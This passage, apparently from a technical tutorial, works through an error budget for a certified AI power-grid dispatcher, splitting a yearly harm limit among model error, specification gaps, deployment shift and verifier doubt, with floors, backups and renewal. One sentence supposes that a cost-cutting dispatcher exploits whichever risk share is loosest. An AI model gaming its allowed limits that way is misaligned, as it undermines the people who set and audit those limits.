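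Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, optimise both the shares and the feedback law, which is the rule the controller uses to correct for disturbances. They point out that older methods, which optimise the two in turn, may not converge even to a locally best solution. Their method sets the shares and picks one of 125 feedback laws prepared in advance at the same time. In an obstacle test, the fastest version took an average of 0.35 seconds per decision, against 224 seconds for trying every law separately. The method still assumes normally distributed disturbances with known statistics.

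The grid operator can't copy these methods directly, because they depend on knowing how much of each share the current plan uses. A path planner can calculate this from its model, but no model shows how much of the specification gap's share is unused. The operator can still revise the split as evidence arrives. If tests and reviews of the verifier support a limit of 0.00003 instead of 0.00005, the operator can move the spare 0.00002 to a source that is proving hard to keep within its share. Under any fixed split, a cost-cutting dispatcher will also tend to exploit whichever share is loosest.

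Within a single share, the operator often knows enough to improve on equal division. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) does this without further optimisation by giving zero risk to constraints that don't apply. For example, a vehicle that stays to the left of an obstacle needs no risk allowance for passing on the right. The grid's world-model share covers 200 line ratings, each allowed a 2 in a million chance of being wrong. If 150 of those lines are so thick that the equipment feeding them could never overheat them, the operator can allow the other 50 a chance of 8 in a million each.

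### Shares that move together

A wider range of cooling rates moves risk from world-model error to the certified residual, and on the grid it lowered the total of the two from 0.0005 to 0.0004. Widening the range further can raise the total again. In the interval models of Cleaveland and colleagues, a wider interval can never improve the certified bound, because the verifier must find the worst case over a larger range. If the engineers widen the intervals again and get a residual of 0.0005 and a world-model error of 0.00005, the total is 0.00055, which is higher than the original 0.0005. The total is lowest at the width where a little more widening would add as much to the residual as it removes from the world-model error.

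The world model's level of detail is another compromise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make verification more tractable but its predictions less accurate. A model that treats each district as a single load may allow a proof that would be infeasible with a model of every street, but it will miss an overloaded cable within a district.

A stricter specification closes gaps but is harder to satisfy and to prove. The rule against cuts of more than ten minutes for ventilator patients reduced the specification gap by 0.0001 but increased the certified residual by 0.0005. A new clause is worth adding only if it reduces the specification gap by more than it increases the other terms combined.

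A longer horizon increases several terms, but at different rates. Over five years, the grid's certified residual grows from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and its specification gap from 0.00015 to 0.00075. World-model error grows from 0.0004 to as much as 0.002 if it consists of errors that can arise anew at every step. Doubt about whether a fixed proof is correct stays at 0.00005. Deployment shift grows fastest. It increases with the square of the time, from 0.0003 to 0.0075, if nobody updates the model and each hidden change adds the same risk for every year it remains. The five-year total can then reach 0.0108, more than twice the 0.005 that five separate annual limits would allow.

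Because of these connections, the operator has to find the best budget by comparing whole designs instead of drawing four separate cost curves. Each design has its own world model, specification, verifier and renewal period, and the operator has to add up all five terms for each one.

### When one share cannot shrink

Sometimes the operator can't realistically get enough evidence to show that a term is below a certain level. Suppose the operator asks a panel of doctors, engineers and emergency planners to review the dispatcher's specification. The panel overlooked the chemical works at first, and will now say only that the specification gap is at most 0.01 per year. The true figure may be much lower, but the operator can't show this by waiting, because by the rule of three it would take 300 years without such harm to support even a limit of 0.01.

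The total becomes

0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0003 + 0.01 + 0.00005 = 0.01085,

almost eleven times the harm bound. If the engineers had a perfect world model, a perfect verifier, a grid that never changed and a proof that forbidden outcomes are impossible, the total would still be 0.01. All that work would reduce it by less than 8%.

A floor below 0.0009 still allows a solution but makes it more expensive. If the smallest gap the panel could defend were 0.0003, the operator would have 0.0006 to split among the other three sources. Under the square-root rule, the total cost would then be 440,000 units, compared with 360,000 without the floor. With a floor of 0.0008, the cost is about 2.6 million. A floor of 0.0009 leaves nothing for the other sources, so no amount of money is enough. It is therefore sensible to look for floors before paying to tighten anything else.

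### Getting back under the limit

The regulator could accept a higher limit, such as 0.011. This might be justified if the existing control room has a 0.02 probability per year of causing a harmful blackout, since the AI would then be an improvement. But this is a decision about how much risk the public should bear, and the engineers should not make it themselves by enlarging a share.

Or the operator could make the guarantee conditional, promising at most 0.00085 per year provided that no harm arises outside the specification's list of forbidden outcomes. The public would still bear the excluded risk, which is the largest in the budget.

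An unallocated margin is a part of the harm bound that the operator assigns to no source. Setting aside 0.0001 of the 0.0009 would raise the minimum cost by 12.5%, from 360,000 to 405,000. The budget could then absorb a modest underestimate in any of its terms, but the margin would be too small to cover a term of 0.01.

The remaining responses reduce the risk itself. One is to have the AI run the grid for less time. If it ran the grid for a single trial month, and the risk were spread evenly over the year, the total for that year would be 0.01085/12, or about 0.0009, which is under the limit. The control room would have to run the grid for the other eleven months. Twelve such trials in a row would bring back the full 0.01085 unless the engineers found and corrected faults after each one. The risk might also not be spread evenly, since a mistranslated rule could do its damage in the first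 week.

The operator can also narrow the task. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that safety for a task-specific AI service can often be defined in terms of its setting, whereas a general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm. The grid's dispatcher is already fairly specialised, but the operator could let only the control room staff order deliberate power cuts. Suppose the panel is then willing to defend a gap of 0.002. The AI's budget would no longer include harm from cuts ordered by the staff, but people would still suffer that harm, so the regulator should check that the combined risk falls.

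Finally, the operator can add a backup. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in *n* uses, they fail together at most once in *n*² uses. A backup for a specification gap must not rely on the same list of hazards, or it will also leave out the chemical works. Batteries at every substation would meet this condition because they could supply a whole district for an hour, whoever lives or works there.

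If the batteries worked in all 49 staged outages, we could say with 99% confidence that their failure probability is at most 9%. The worst-case formula of Bishop and colleagues combines the 1% doubt with the 9% bound to give a single failure probability of 0.01 + 0.09 − 0.0009, or about 1 in 10. The batteries would then cut the gap to a tenth of its size, provided that the staged outages resemble real ones, the AI cannot control the batteries, and a heat wave that causes an outage does not also disable them.

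Neither measure is enough alone. Narrowing the task brings the total to 0.00285, and the batteries bring it to 0.00185. Together they reduce the gap to 0.0002 and the total to 0.00105, which is still slightly too high. Renewing the certificate monthly can remove the excess, since it lowers deployment shift to about 0.0002, even with a monitor that misses 2% of changes.

| Term | Original budget | With the floor | Revised budget | Main support for the revised figure |
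|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified residual | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | The certificate |
| World-model error | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | Tests of the lines, and judgement about omissions |
| Deployment shift | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | Staged changes, monthly renewal, and a judged rate of change |
| Specification gap | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | The panel's judgement and 49 staged outages |
| Verifier unsoundness | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Planted false certificates, and judgement about the proof checker |
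| Unallocated margin | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | |
| Total | 0.001 | 0.01085 | 0.001 | |

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require developers to keep a ledger like this, which divides a limit on real harm among the four error sources.

The revised budget counts the batteries' benefit only in the specification gap. The batteries might also prevent some harm from other causes, but they would be empty within an hour, and a forbidden blackout lasts longer than that. The panel's 0.002 is the figure most open to dispute. If it should have been 0.0025, the gap rises to 0.00025 and uses up the whole margin, and at 0.003 the dispatcher would exceed its error budget.
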